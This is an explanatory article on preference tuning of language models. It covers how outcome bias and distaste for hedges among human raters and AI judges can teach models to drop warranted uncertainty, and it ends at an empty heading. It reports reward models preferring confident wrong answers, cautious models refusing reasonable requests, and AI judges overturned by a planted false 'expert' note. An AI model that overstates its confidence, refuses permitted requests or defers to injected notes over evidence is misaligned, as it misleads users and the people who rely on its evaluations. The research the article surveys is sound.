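# Human raters rewarding lucky answers over well-reasoned uncertain ones

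## How preference labels become a reward, and what calibration means

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant partly by asking people which of two answers is better. A program learns to predict those choices, and further training pushes the model towards the kind of answer people chose. The method suits qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as clarity or tact. It also assumes that people choose for good reasons, which is less safe to assume when a question is uncertain. A weather forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance may have read the evidence correctly, yet if it rains, people may think less of her than of a colleague who promised rain on no evidence. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision or an answer higher because it happened to turn out well, even though the information available at the time was the same. If raters have that bias, or simply like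 answers that sound sure, a model may learn to drop its hedges, the words or numbers that show an answer is uncertain.

### From a rater's choice to a reward

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, gives the example of a large untuned model continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies Bush's name, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia. Developers first train such a model on examples of questions with good answers until it replies in that form, and then begin preference tuning.

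Suppose an importer asks on Monday whether a shipment will clear customs by Friday, and the evidence that day supports a 70% chance. The model writes two answers. Answer A gives about a 70% chance, because the papers are in order but the port has a backlog and inspects some cargo of this type. Answer B is only "Yes, it will certainly clear by Friday." A rater reads both and picks one, and that choice is a preference label.

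OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT set the pattern for this kind of training. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers and then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts. The contractors preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Many developers now use a strong language model instead of a person to compare answers, though Lambert reports that the leading labs still guard their human preference data as a competitive asset.

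A preference label holds very little information. Some rating forms let people mark how strongly they prefer an answer, such as on an eight-point scale, but developers usually reduce this to a win or loss before training. Lambert points out that the winner only has to beat the other answer on the screen, and both may be wrong. The label also leaves out the rater's reasons, so someone who picks answer B for its confident tone produces the same data point as someone who picks it after checking the port's records.

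From these labels developers fit a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score. The Bradley–Terry model connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores three points higher, 95%. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the network until the formula gives high probability to the choices raters made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.31 when the preferred answer scores one point higher than the other, and 1.31 when it scores one point lower.

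Then the language model itself goes back into training. It writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model so as to raise

average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 0.23 points of reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the language model can end up producing only a handful of high-scoring answers.

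The same paper gives the exact solution to this trade-off. The ideal tuned model multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose raters prefer B to A 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward lead of 0.2 points. With β at 0.1, that lead multiplies the odds of B over A by about 7.4. After ideal tuning, a model that started out writing the two answers equally often would write B 88% of the time when it wrote either. Real training stops short of the ideal, but it can still turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model.

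Most training on preference labels uses one of three algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), makes answers that scored better than expected more likely, and clips each update so that a large change in probabilities brings no added gain. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the labels, raising the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), works much like PPO but drops the extra network that estimates how good an answer to expect. Instead, it compares each answer's score with the scores of a group of answers to the same prompt. Switching from PPO to DPO does not protect against bad labels, because DPO fits the same Bradley–Terry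 formula to the same choices.

### What calibration means

Calibration provides a standard for judging whether tuning has made a model overconfident. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses the usual definition, that among the answers a system gives with confidence p, a fraction p should be correct. If a model gives 100 shipments a 70% chance of clearing, about 70 of them should clear. A single shipment can't confirm or refute a 70% forecast. A perfectly calibrated model may still not be useful. If 70% of shipments clear at a port, a model that answers "70%" for every shipment is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the importer tell which ones are more likely to clear.

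A model's confidence can be read from several signals. Verbalized confidence is what the model states in its answer, such as "I am 80% sure". The model also assigns a probability to each word it writes, and this internal confidence might be 95% for the same answer. Hedges such as "probably" or "I may be wrong" also express confidence, but less exactly. Researchers disagree about which of these signals is best calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies with conflicting conclusions about stated and internal confidence, and finds that which signal looks better can depend on the measurement method, even when the answers stay the same. The dispute makes little practical difference to readers, who see only the stated confidence and hedges in the text, as raters do.

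The most common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and 50 at 60%. If 70% of the first group and 60% of the second are right, the gaps are 0.20 and 0, and the ECE is 0.10. The known weaknesses of ECE are that it depends on how the answers are grouped, and that a model can bring it close to zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence every time, as the "70% for everything" model above does.

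The Brier score is harder to game because forecasters get their best expected score by stating their honest probability. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the shipment clears and 0.49 if it does not. When the true chance is 70%, that forecast has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Stating either 90% or 50% instead gives an expected score of 0.25, and stating 100% gives 0.30.

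*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) gives the general definition. A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when the stated probability matches the true one. Its examples include the Brier score and the logarithmic score, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper, such as the Brier score without the squaring, where the penalty is the distance between forecast and outcome. If the true probability is 70%, a forecast of 70% then has an average penalty of 0.42 and a forecast of 100% only 0.30, so the rule rewards forecasters for exaggerating.

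Measuring calibration requires only a confidence figure and a right-or-wrong verdict for each answer, and most benchmarks already provide a way to get both. Yet Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Good reasoning and good luck

On Friday, the shipment either clears or sits in a warehouse. Two answers and two results give four combinations, shown here with their Brier scores.

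| | Shipment clears (70 times in 100) | Customs holds it (30 times in 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A: "about 70%", with reasons | Good reasoning, good result: 0.09 | Good reasoning, bad result: 0.49 |
| Answer B: "certainly" | Bad reasoning, good result: 0 | Bad reasoning, bad result: 1 |

In the left-hand column, which covers the seven in ten shipments that clear, answer B looks like a bold call that proved right and answer A looks like fence-sitting. B also has the better Brier score in those cases, 0 to A's 0.09. But A has the better average over both columns, 0.21 against 0.30, because the score penalizes B's false certainty so heavily when a shipment doesn't clear. A preference label leaves out that penalty. It records that B won on the shipments that cleared and lost on the others, but not by how much, and this loss of information largely determines what a reward model learns from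 outcomes.

Judgments in the right-hand column can also be unfair. An importer who read answer A, made no backup plan and then lost a customer may well feel that the model got it wrong, even though A's reasoning was sound and three in ten shipments were bound to get stuck.

### Two routes to the wrong label

A rater might choose answer B because the shipment cleared. This is outcome bias, which psychologists have measured in experiments on how people judge decisions, and it requires the rater to know the result. A rater might also choose B on Monday, while the shipment is still at sea, because B sounds knowledgeable. Raters can form that preference from the text of the two answers alone, so withholding the result prevents outcome bias but doesn't stop them from favoring answers that sound knowledgeable.

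In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on two versions of each answer from a standard test set. One version had a random confidence score from 7 to 10 attached, and the other had a random score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence version, even for answers that the test set marks as the worse of a pair. Preference datasets rarely include explicit confidence scores, so the models must have learned this preference from something else, perhaps the tone of the answers that raters chose. The experiment doesn't show how much of the preference comes from people.

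Raters are sometimes right to dislike hedging. Ouyang and colleagues list "long hedging answers to simple questions" among InstructGPT's mistakes, and a rater is right to mark down three sentences of caveats about the capital of France. But it is an error to treat a 70% probability on a customs forecast as the same kind of padding.

A rater can know the result in a few settings, such as when labelling a forecast after its date has passed or judging a question with an answer key. Lambert describes preference data for mathematics in which the chosen answer is correct and the rejected one is incorrect, with no human judgement of the reasoning. A related method drops the comparison and gives the model one point for a correct final answer and zero otherwise. Damani and colleagues object that this rewards a lucky guess as much as a confident, correct answer, and treats "I don't know" like a mistake.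 On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess scores a quarter of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero.

The remaining raters are users of a finished product. Chat applications often put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons next to each reply. An importer might press one on Monday based on the text alone, or return on Saturday and press it based on how the week turned out.

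Paid raters make most comparisons long before any result is known. Developers want labels on their current model's outputs, because comparisons of an older model's text are less useful for training the new one, and Lambert describes contracts under which vendors deliver the data in weekly batches. Waiting three months for an event to resolve fits badly into that schedule. Many prompts also have no result to wait for. Among the prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model, 45.6% asked the model to generate text, such as a story, and another 11.2% asked for brainstorming; open and closed questions together made up 15%. Judging by the result is therefore largely confined to forecasts, answer keys and late feedback from users, whereas a confident tone can sway a rater on almost any prompt.

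## Evidence that people judge a decision by how it turned out

Judging by results is often sensible. If a customs broker's shipments keep clearing on time, she probably knows her trade. So to show outcome bias, an experiment has to present the same decision with different results and tell the judges everything the decision maker knew, so that the result gives them no further evidence about the quality of the thinking. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments with this design, and most later work builds on them.

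### One decision, two results

Their best-known case concerns a 55-year-old man who has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. Subjects, who were reminded to evaluate the decision itself and the thinking behind it, rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died.

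This was one of 15 medical cases in Experiment 1, which had only 20 subjects, all students at the University of Pennsylvania. Each subject rated both versions of a case, with other cases in between. Over seven matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the result was good. Subjects rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons, the failed version higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. Many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the design probably shrank the effect. The gap between versions exceeded a full point in a case where a physician had chosen between two equally good diagnostic tests, and it disappeared in a case about a foot infection.

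| Experiment | Subjects | What they judged | Difference between good and bad results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Medical decisions, −3 to 3 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 41 | Medical decisions, −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0, depending on the type of case |
| 3 | 40 | Money gambles, −30 to 30 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 29 | Medical decisions, −30 to 30, and the physician's competence, 0 to 100 | 2.9 and 3.4 |
| 5 | 111 | Whether to let another student gamble on their behalf | More willing after wins, less willing after losses |

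The later experiments ruled out other explanations. Subjects in the medical cases might have suspected that the physician knew things the description left out, so Experiment 3 used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. A man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. Subjects rated the decision to gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's outcome affected the ratings even when he turned it down. Subjects rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

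Another worry was that "bad decision" in everyday speech can simply mean a decision that ended badly. In Experiment 4, Baron and Hershey also asked how competent the physician would be in future, and explained that other hospital staff carried out the operation. They discarded ratings from anyone who thought the result ought to count. The difference shrank to 2.9 points on a 60-point scale but was still statistically significant.

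In Experiment 5, a student draws two cards, and each red card wins $20 for the student and $20 for the subject. The student draws first from a "mystery deck" with an unknown share of red cards, then switches to a deck that is half red. Switching after a win is a mistake, because a red card suggests that the mystery deck is more than half red. If every mix was equally likely at the start, one red card raises the expected share of red to two thirds. Switching after a loss is correct, so the student who lost reasoned better. Each subject saw only one result, either two wins or two losses. But after two wins, 13 subjects became more willing to let the student choose for them again and 1 became less willing, while after two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less. The rest, about half of each group, didn't change their minds. All the subjects were taking Baron's course on decision making.

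Subjects rarely noticed that results affected their ratings. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight people in Experiment 1 whether results should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but all seven who said no showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, yet they had rated the successful versions between 0.29 and 1.43 points higher. In Experiment 5, only one subject who showed the bias gave the result as a reason. Many of those who saw losses criticized the student for touching the mystery deck at all. Labellers asked to explain their choices could therefore give plausible criticism of the reasoning even when the result had driven the choice.

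Baron and Hershey could explain only part of the effect. One possible explanation was that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. In Experiment 2 they asked subjects how much each argument mattered. The answers shifted with the result when a physician had decided on surgery, but not when the patient had decided or in cases about testing, though the bias appeared in those cases too. Some subjects seemed to treat luck as a personal trait. One wrote that a good result "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". Others may have applied a useful rule of thumb, that bad results come from bad decisions, where it didn't fit.

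### Larger samples

Experiment 1 had only twenty students, too few to support a general claim about people. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it online with 692 participants, following a plan registered in advance. Each participant saw only one result per decision, so they had no earlier answer to remember and repeat. The gap between ratings after success and after failure was 0.21 to 0.53 standard deviations in the original, depending on the case, and 0.77 to 1.10 in the replication. The two designs call for different formulas, so these figures aren't strictly comparable. If ratings follow a bell curve, the new figures mean that a random person who saw the success would rate the decision higher than a random person who saw the failure 71% to 78% of the time. Among participants who said that results should not count, the gap was still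 0.64 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.21 to 1.08.

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 2,058 Americans, also included the heart operation, but the stated risk differed between the two versions. People who read that the patient survived were told that the operation kills 8% of patients, while those who read that he died were told 2%. Anyone going by the odds should have rated the decision that ended in death higher. On the scale from −3 to 3, the average rating was 1.66 after success and 0.88 after death. About four weeks later, the same people rated the same versions again, and the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. The true effect of the result is probably larger than these gaps, since the lower stated risk should have raised the ratings after death.

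### Coaches, employers and pilots

People might judge decisions more carefully when mistakes have serious consequences for them, which is not the case when they fill in a questionnaire. Professional basketball coaches have strong reasons to judge their own choices well. Yet Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, found that coaches are more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was narrow. A team that loses by a point has played about as well as one that wins by a point, so the result is almost no evidence of whether the strategy was sound. Coaches also made more changes after expected losses and after losses with causes outside the team's control. In a 2011 working paper with the same title, Lefgren and colleagues had found the same pattern among football coaches. Coaches could be making some of these changes to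 satisfy owners and fans, who judge by results themselves.

*Understanding outcome bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019) reports a laboratory experiment with incentives in which one person judged another whose effort was fully visible, so the judge did not need to infer it from the result. Luck still swayed the judgments, which weakened the other person's incentive to try hard. Having independent third parties judge instead did not solve the problem. This matters for preference data because hired labellers are also third parties, with no stake in whether the importer's shipment arrives. Experience may not help much either. PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* describes a study in which experienced pilots also judged past decisions by their results.

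### Expecting to be judged by the result

Outcome bias can influence a choice before anyone knows the result. In *Prospective Outcome Bias*, Lewis and Simmons (2020) first asked 403 people to imagine a raffle with 100 numbers and a $200 gift card as the prize. Some already held 60 numbers and others 30, and all of them paid $10 for ten more, which raised everyone's chances by 10 percentage points. The winning number was 50, so the people who started with 60 numbers would have won without the purchase, and the people who started with 30 lost despite it. The winners rated the purchase 4.59 on a seven-point scale, and the losers rated it 3.18.

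If people foresee this feeling, they should pay more to improve their chances when they already expect to win. Lewis and Simmons express the idea as a weighted average:

willingness to pay = (1 − w) × value of the improvement + w × expected value afterwards

Here w is the weight that people give to how things will probably turn out. If w is 0.2 and the prize is $10, raising the chance of winning from 80% to 90% is worth 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $9 = $2.60. The same 10-point improvement from 10% to 20% is worth only $1.20. Behaviour followed this pattern in one experiment, where people could do tedious typing to raise their chance of winning small prizes, such as from 3% to 15% or from 85% to 97% for a $5 gift card. The odds that they agreed to type were 3.45 times as high when their chances were already good.

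A labeller on Monday might likewise lean towards "certainly", because it will probably look right on Friday. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the effect may be weak. Lewis and Simmons argue that people worry about justifying a choice mainly when they have to give something up for it, and a labeller gives up nothing by clicking on answer B.

### When a result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey accept that results are sometimes fair evidence about a decision, mainly when the decision maker had information that the judge lacks. For example, it is reasonable for governments to investigate space-shuttle accidents and not successful launches, because someone is more likely to have ignored a warning before a disaster than before a success. Results also help in judging a decision when the decision maker has a motive to misreport what they knew.

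For a client who knows nothing else about a customs broker, results are useful evidence of skill, but a single result leaves plenty of doubt. Suppose half of all brokers are experts whose predictions are right 80% of the time, and the other half are guessers who are right 50% of the time. One correct prediction raises the chance that a broker is an expert from 50% to 62%, and one wrong prediction lowers it to 29%. Eight correct predictions out of ten raise it to 87%.

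Results can also teach people the odds. Someone who doesn't know how many red cards a deck holds learns from each draw and can choose better next time, but whoever made the last choice didn't have that information.

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, argues that results can directly score decision quality only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision maker had the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities. Helzner declined to make those assumptions when studying how language models sort insurance claims.

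Baron and Hershey designed the experiments to rule this defence out by giving subjects the probabilities and telling them that the decision maker had no other information. They concede that some subjects may not have believed this. Such doubt is plausible when the decision maker is a physician, who might have noticed something about the patient, but much less so when he is a man betting on a fair roulette wheel. It also doesn't explain Experiment 5, where subjects who used the results carefully would have trusted the loser more.

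For a model's answers, the defence depends on how much reasoning the answer shows. Answer A in the customs example gives reasons that a rater can check directly, so Friday's result adds little. Answer B gives no reasons, so the shipment clearing would make it somewhat more likely that the model had good grounds for its certainty. A rater could fairly give B a little credit for that, but has no good reason to mark A down for saying 70%.

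### From patients and gamblers to preference labels

No published experiment has turned up in which labellers rated the same hedged or probabilistic model answer under different outcomes, so the case for outcome bias in preference labels rests on analogy. The nearest real example is the reaction to the 2016 US presidential election. Nate Silver's forecast gave Hillary Clinton a 71.4% chance, while other forecasts went as high as 99%. When Clinton lost, critics accused the forecasters of ignorance or bias, and Behavioral Scientist's *Mad at Nate Silver About Election 2016?* suggested that the critics were showing outcome bias. Events with a 28.6% chance happen about two times in seven, so the loss was weak evidence against Silver's forecast and much stronger evidence against a 99% forecast. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.51 and 0.98 respectively. The episode is only an illustration,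 because nobody knows what the same critics would have said about the 71.4% if Clinton had won.

The experiments resemble a labeller's job in several ways. Subjects evaluated someone else's thinking, had no stake in the result, and were told to judge the quality of the reasoning. Most of those asked agreed that this was the right standard. They still showed the bias, so a line in the labelling guidelines telling people to ignore the result is unlikely to be enough to prevent it.

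The size of the effect among labellers is hard to predict because their task differs from the experiments in two ways. First, a physician either operates or doesn't, whereas an answer of "about 70%" includes a warning that the shipment may not clear. Some labellers may give credit for that warning, while others may see it as a failure to commit. Second, experimental subjects rated one decision at a time, but a labeller compares two answers, so the result may count in favour of one and against the other. That could strengthen the bias, which would matter most in close comparisons, where a small shift is enough to flip the label.

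Labellers who know the result may also have hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an event was more predictable than it was. Baron and Hershey ruled this out in their experiments by stating the probabilities. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch studied people looking back on the 2012 London Olympics, and found that how successful the Games seemed and how foreseeable that success seemed had independent effects. Once the shipment has cleared, a forecast of 70% may look like an underestimate, even to a labeller who tries to ignore the result.

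### Model judges

Language models now do much of this rating work, and they may not share the human bias. Toubia and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini imitate each of their survey participants, using that person's answers to other questions. In the heart case, the imitations approved of the physician's decision, with no significant difference between when the patient lived and when the patient died. This is only weak evidence that model judges lack the bias. The imitations were far more willing than real people to accept a risky vaccine, so their answers may simply reflect more trust in doctors. The heart case is also decades old, so it may have been in the model's training data.

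A closer test for answers to questions measures "fallacy oversight", in which a judge overlooks broken logic because the final answer is right. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran this test on 500 mathematics and science questions in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. Each question had two answers that reached the correct result, one better written than the other. A language model then replaced the reasoning in the better-written answer with nonsense but kept the conclusion. A judge that reads the reasoning should then switch to the other answer.

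After an adjustment for verdicts that change at random, GPT-3.5 Turbo missed the flaw in 35 of every 100 cases. GPT-4o, from 2024, missed 1. Among five models from 2026, the figures were 2 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 4 for Qwen3.8-27B, 5 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 7 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 10 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text and are much cheaper to run. These missed between 1 and 12.

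These rates are low, but the flaws were easy to spot. The rewriter was told to make the reasoning as convoluted and incorrect as possible. In one example, a magazine's price depends on the number of unicorn horns in a fairy's tale. A plausible algebra slip that happens to give the right number would be much harder to catch. Both answers in every pair were also correct, so no judge had to choose between a lucky answer and a well-reasoned one that turned out wrong.

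## How raters and model judges treat hedged answers

Raters who compare answers A and B on Monday can judge only the text, and the obvious difference is that only A hedges. Some researchers have counted how often people choose hedged text in existing preference data. Others have changed how sure a single answer sounds and checked whether its rating changed. Hedging usually lowers an answer's rating, and the drop tends to be larger when a model does the judging.

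### Missed errors in assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early controlled test in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added hidden instructions to some of the requests. One instruction was to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if unfamiliar with the topic. Another was to give an authoritative, assertive and persuasive answer. One group of crowdworkers scored the quality of the 1,500 answers from 1 to 5, a second group marked errors, and a third rated how assertive each answer was. The hidden instructions might also have changed how many mistakes the models actually made, so Hosking and colleagues checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

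| Hidden instruction | Factual errors reported by crowdworkers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most factual errors, but crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in them. The workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so either many didn't look or a confident tone persuaded them that they didn't need to. The cautious answers had fewer real errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

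Quality scores rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68 (1 would be perfect). This is weaker evidence of a bias, because good answers may simply sound more assertive, and Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation can't show which causes which. One of the five models also sounded less assertive than the others at the same quality, so an answer can score well without sounding confident.

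Besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction raised the share of answers that refused a reasonable request from 3.5% to 24%, and a refusal is a poor answer however polite it is. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main error comparison and report that including them doesn't significantly change the conclusions. But an answer can get worse without becoming a refusal. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model under the cautious instruction replied that it didn't know much about that but could explain how to make regular gin. A rater who marks this down is not showing a bias against hedges. The finding about missed errors is better supported, because raters' judgments can be compared with the researchers' own checks.

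### What annotators chose

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same preference in data that developers train models on. To list the phrases that models use to express confidence, they first put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. They used 49 different prompts, most of which asked the models to express certainty or doubt. From the answers they compiled 76 "strengtheners", such as "I'm 100% certain", and 105 "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure, maybe". They revised the search patterns for these phrases six times, until hand checks showed more than 90% accuracy.

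They then searched four preference datasets that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, had used to train a public reward model. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the texts that annotators chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. When the two texts in a pair differed, annotators chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than strengthened text. They also preferred plain text to strengthened text, again by 9%.

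So the annotators penalized uncertainty but did not favour added certainty. A rater who picks "Yes, it will certainly clear by Friday" over "about 70%" may be reacting to the hedge in the second answer, not to the word "certainly" in the first. The rater might have liked "Yes, it will clear by Friday" even more.

That plain version is no more honest, because readers take a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of answers to hard questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They chose to rely on confidently worded answers 89% of the time, plain ones 86% and hedged ones about 10%. A model that learns from such labels to stop hedging can therefore mislead people even if it never adds confident language.

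The gaps in the preference data are small, but tuning can magnify them. Under the formula for ideal tuning, with β at 0.1, a 53% preference for unhedged answers turns an even split between hedged and unhedged answers into 23% hedged and 77% unhedged. The gaps come from counting existing text, so hedged answers may have lost for other reasons, such as being wrong. One of the four datasets is described as synthetic, which suggests that not every label came from a person.

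The reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger preference. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain replies an average score of 4.03, strengthened replies 0.82 and hedged replies −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, those averages mean that a plain reply would beat a hedged one more than 99% of the time, and a strengthened reply would do so 94% of the time. This doesn't prove that the reward model exaggerated people's preferences, because the datasets cover many kinds of requests and people may find "I'm not sure, maybe" especially annoying in a reply about a capital city. But the order matches the labels, with plain text first and hedged text last.

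### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran eleven experiments in which participants received advice about an uncertain event. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a numerical probability or a range, or who said that one result was more likely than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they tended to pick the one who gave uncertain advice over the one who gave certain advice.

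On this evidence, people dislike advisers who seem unsure of themselves, but they don't generally object to probabilities. An adviser can be quite confident that the chance is 70%. This matters for the customs example because answer A gives a probability with reasons, while many of the weakeners in Zhou and colleagues' list are statements of self-doubt. Zhou and colleagues also left phrases such as "Confidence: 90%" out of the set they tested on people. The measured penalty on weakeners may therefore overstate how harshly raters would treat answer A. On the other hand, participants in the advice experiments were judging human forecasters, whereas a labeller may expect a computer to just know the answer.

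### Newer reward models

Developers have built much better reward models since OpenAssistant's. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, retested the OpenAssistant model alongside four newer ones, including the one at the top of a public leaderboard. They took questions from four sets covering mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, and wrote each answer both as "The answer is X" and as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X".

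A sensible reward model that can do the task should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer last. All five models reversed the last two, preferring direct wrong answers to hedged ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. This fits Leng and colleagues' finding that reward models favour high confidence scores, and it shows that several years of progress have not removed the problem.

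Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the penalty without retraining the reward model. The model turns each answer into a long list of numbers before it computes a score. They averaged these lists separately for hedged and direct answers, and treated the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then subtracted each answer's component along that direction and computed the score from what was left.

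The correction reduced the bias in all five models. Their average accuracy on a general test of reward models was 70.1% both before and after, so the penalty on hedges hadn't been helping them judge answers in general. After the correction, the models preferred direct answers on questions where they could already tell the correct answer from the wrong one, and hedged answers on questions where they couldn't. Fein and colleagues used questions with known answers and a single hedging phrase. They did not train a language model with the corrected rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a model would hedge in the right places.

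### Model judges with the answer in front of them

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a set of tests for how model judges react to strengtheners and weakeners. In one task, the judge sees a question, a reference answer and a model's answer, and decides whether that answer is correct. In the other, it picks the correct one of two answers. The strengtheners and weakeners were the most frequent phrases from Zhou and colleagues' list. GPT-4o added them, and people checked that the results read naturally.

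| Judge | Correct answers accepted: plain / hedged | Correct answer picked from a pair: both plain / only the correct one hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% / 47.8% | 77.0% / 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% / 91.8% | 88.5% / 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% / 77.4% | 77.3% / 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% / 88.5% | 92.9% / 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% / 73.7% | 93.3% / 88.3% |

The middle column, which covers answers written by GPT-4, is more surprising. GPT-4o rejected about a quarter of the correct answers when they contained a hedge, up from about 7%, even though it had the reference answer and so had no reason to change its verdict. GPT-4 Turbo was slightly more lenient towards hedged answers in this task, but it marked them down when comparing pairs of answers, as the other judges did. Strengtheners also lowered accuracy for most judges, though by much less.

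The penalty for hedging can be large enough to reverse a ranking of models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. After the experimenters added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, they won 22.8%.

People did much better at the first task. Nine human judges, three for each version, marked 100 answers against the reference. They were right 87.3% of the time on both plain and strengthened answers, and 87.0% on hedged ones. The group is small, but the result suggests that hedges don't confuse people who have an answer key and only need to decide whether an answer is correct. The annotators behind the preference datasets had to say which text was better, so they could agree that a hedged answer was true and still like it less. Giving raters a reference answer and a narrower question might therefore remove much of the penalty people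 give hedged answers, at least where a reference answer exists, which it doesn't for a shipment still at sea.

The judges in that test date from 2024 or earlier. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent judges, which had tools to inspect files, query databases and run code, on deciding whether an AI agent had completed a task. Adding a false note that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct decisions. In a related test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the note's influence grew steadily as its wording went from "might" to "appears", "likely" and "definitely".

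In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models, the judge investigated and reached the right conclusion, then deferred to the note anyway. Brown and colleagues' result shows that confident wording still sways recent judges, even when they can check the facts. They didn't measure a penalty on hedged answers, though, because the note was a comment on the work and not part of it.

### Vague answers that contain no hedge

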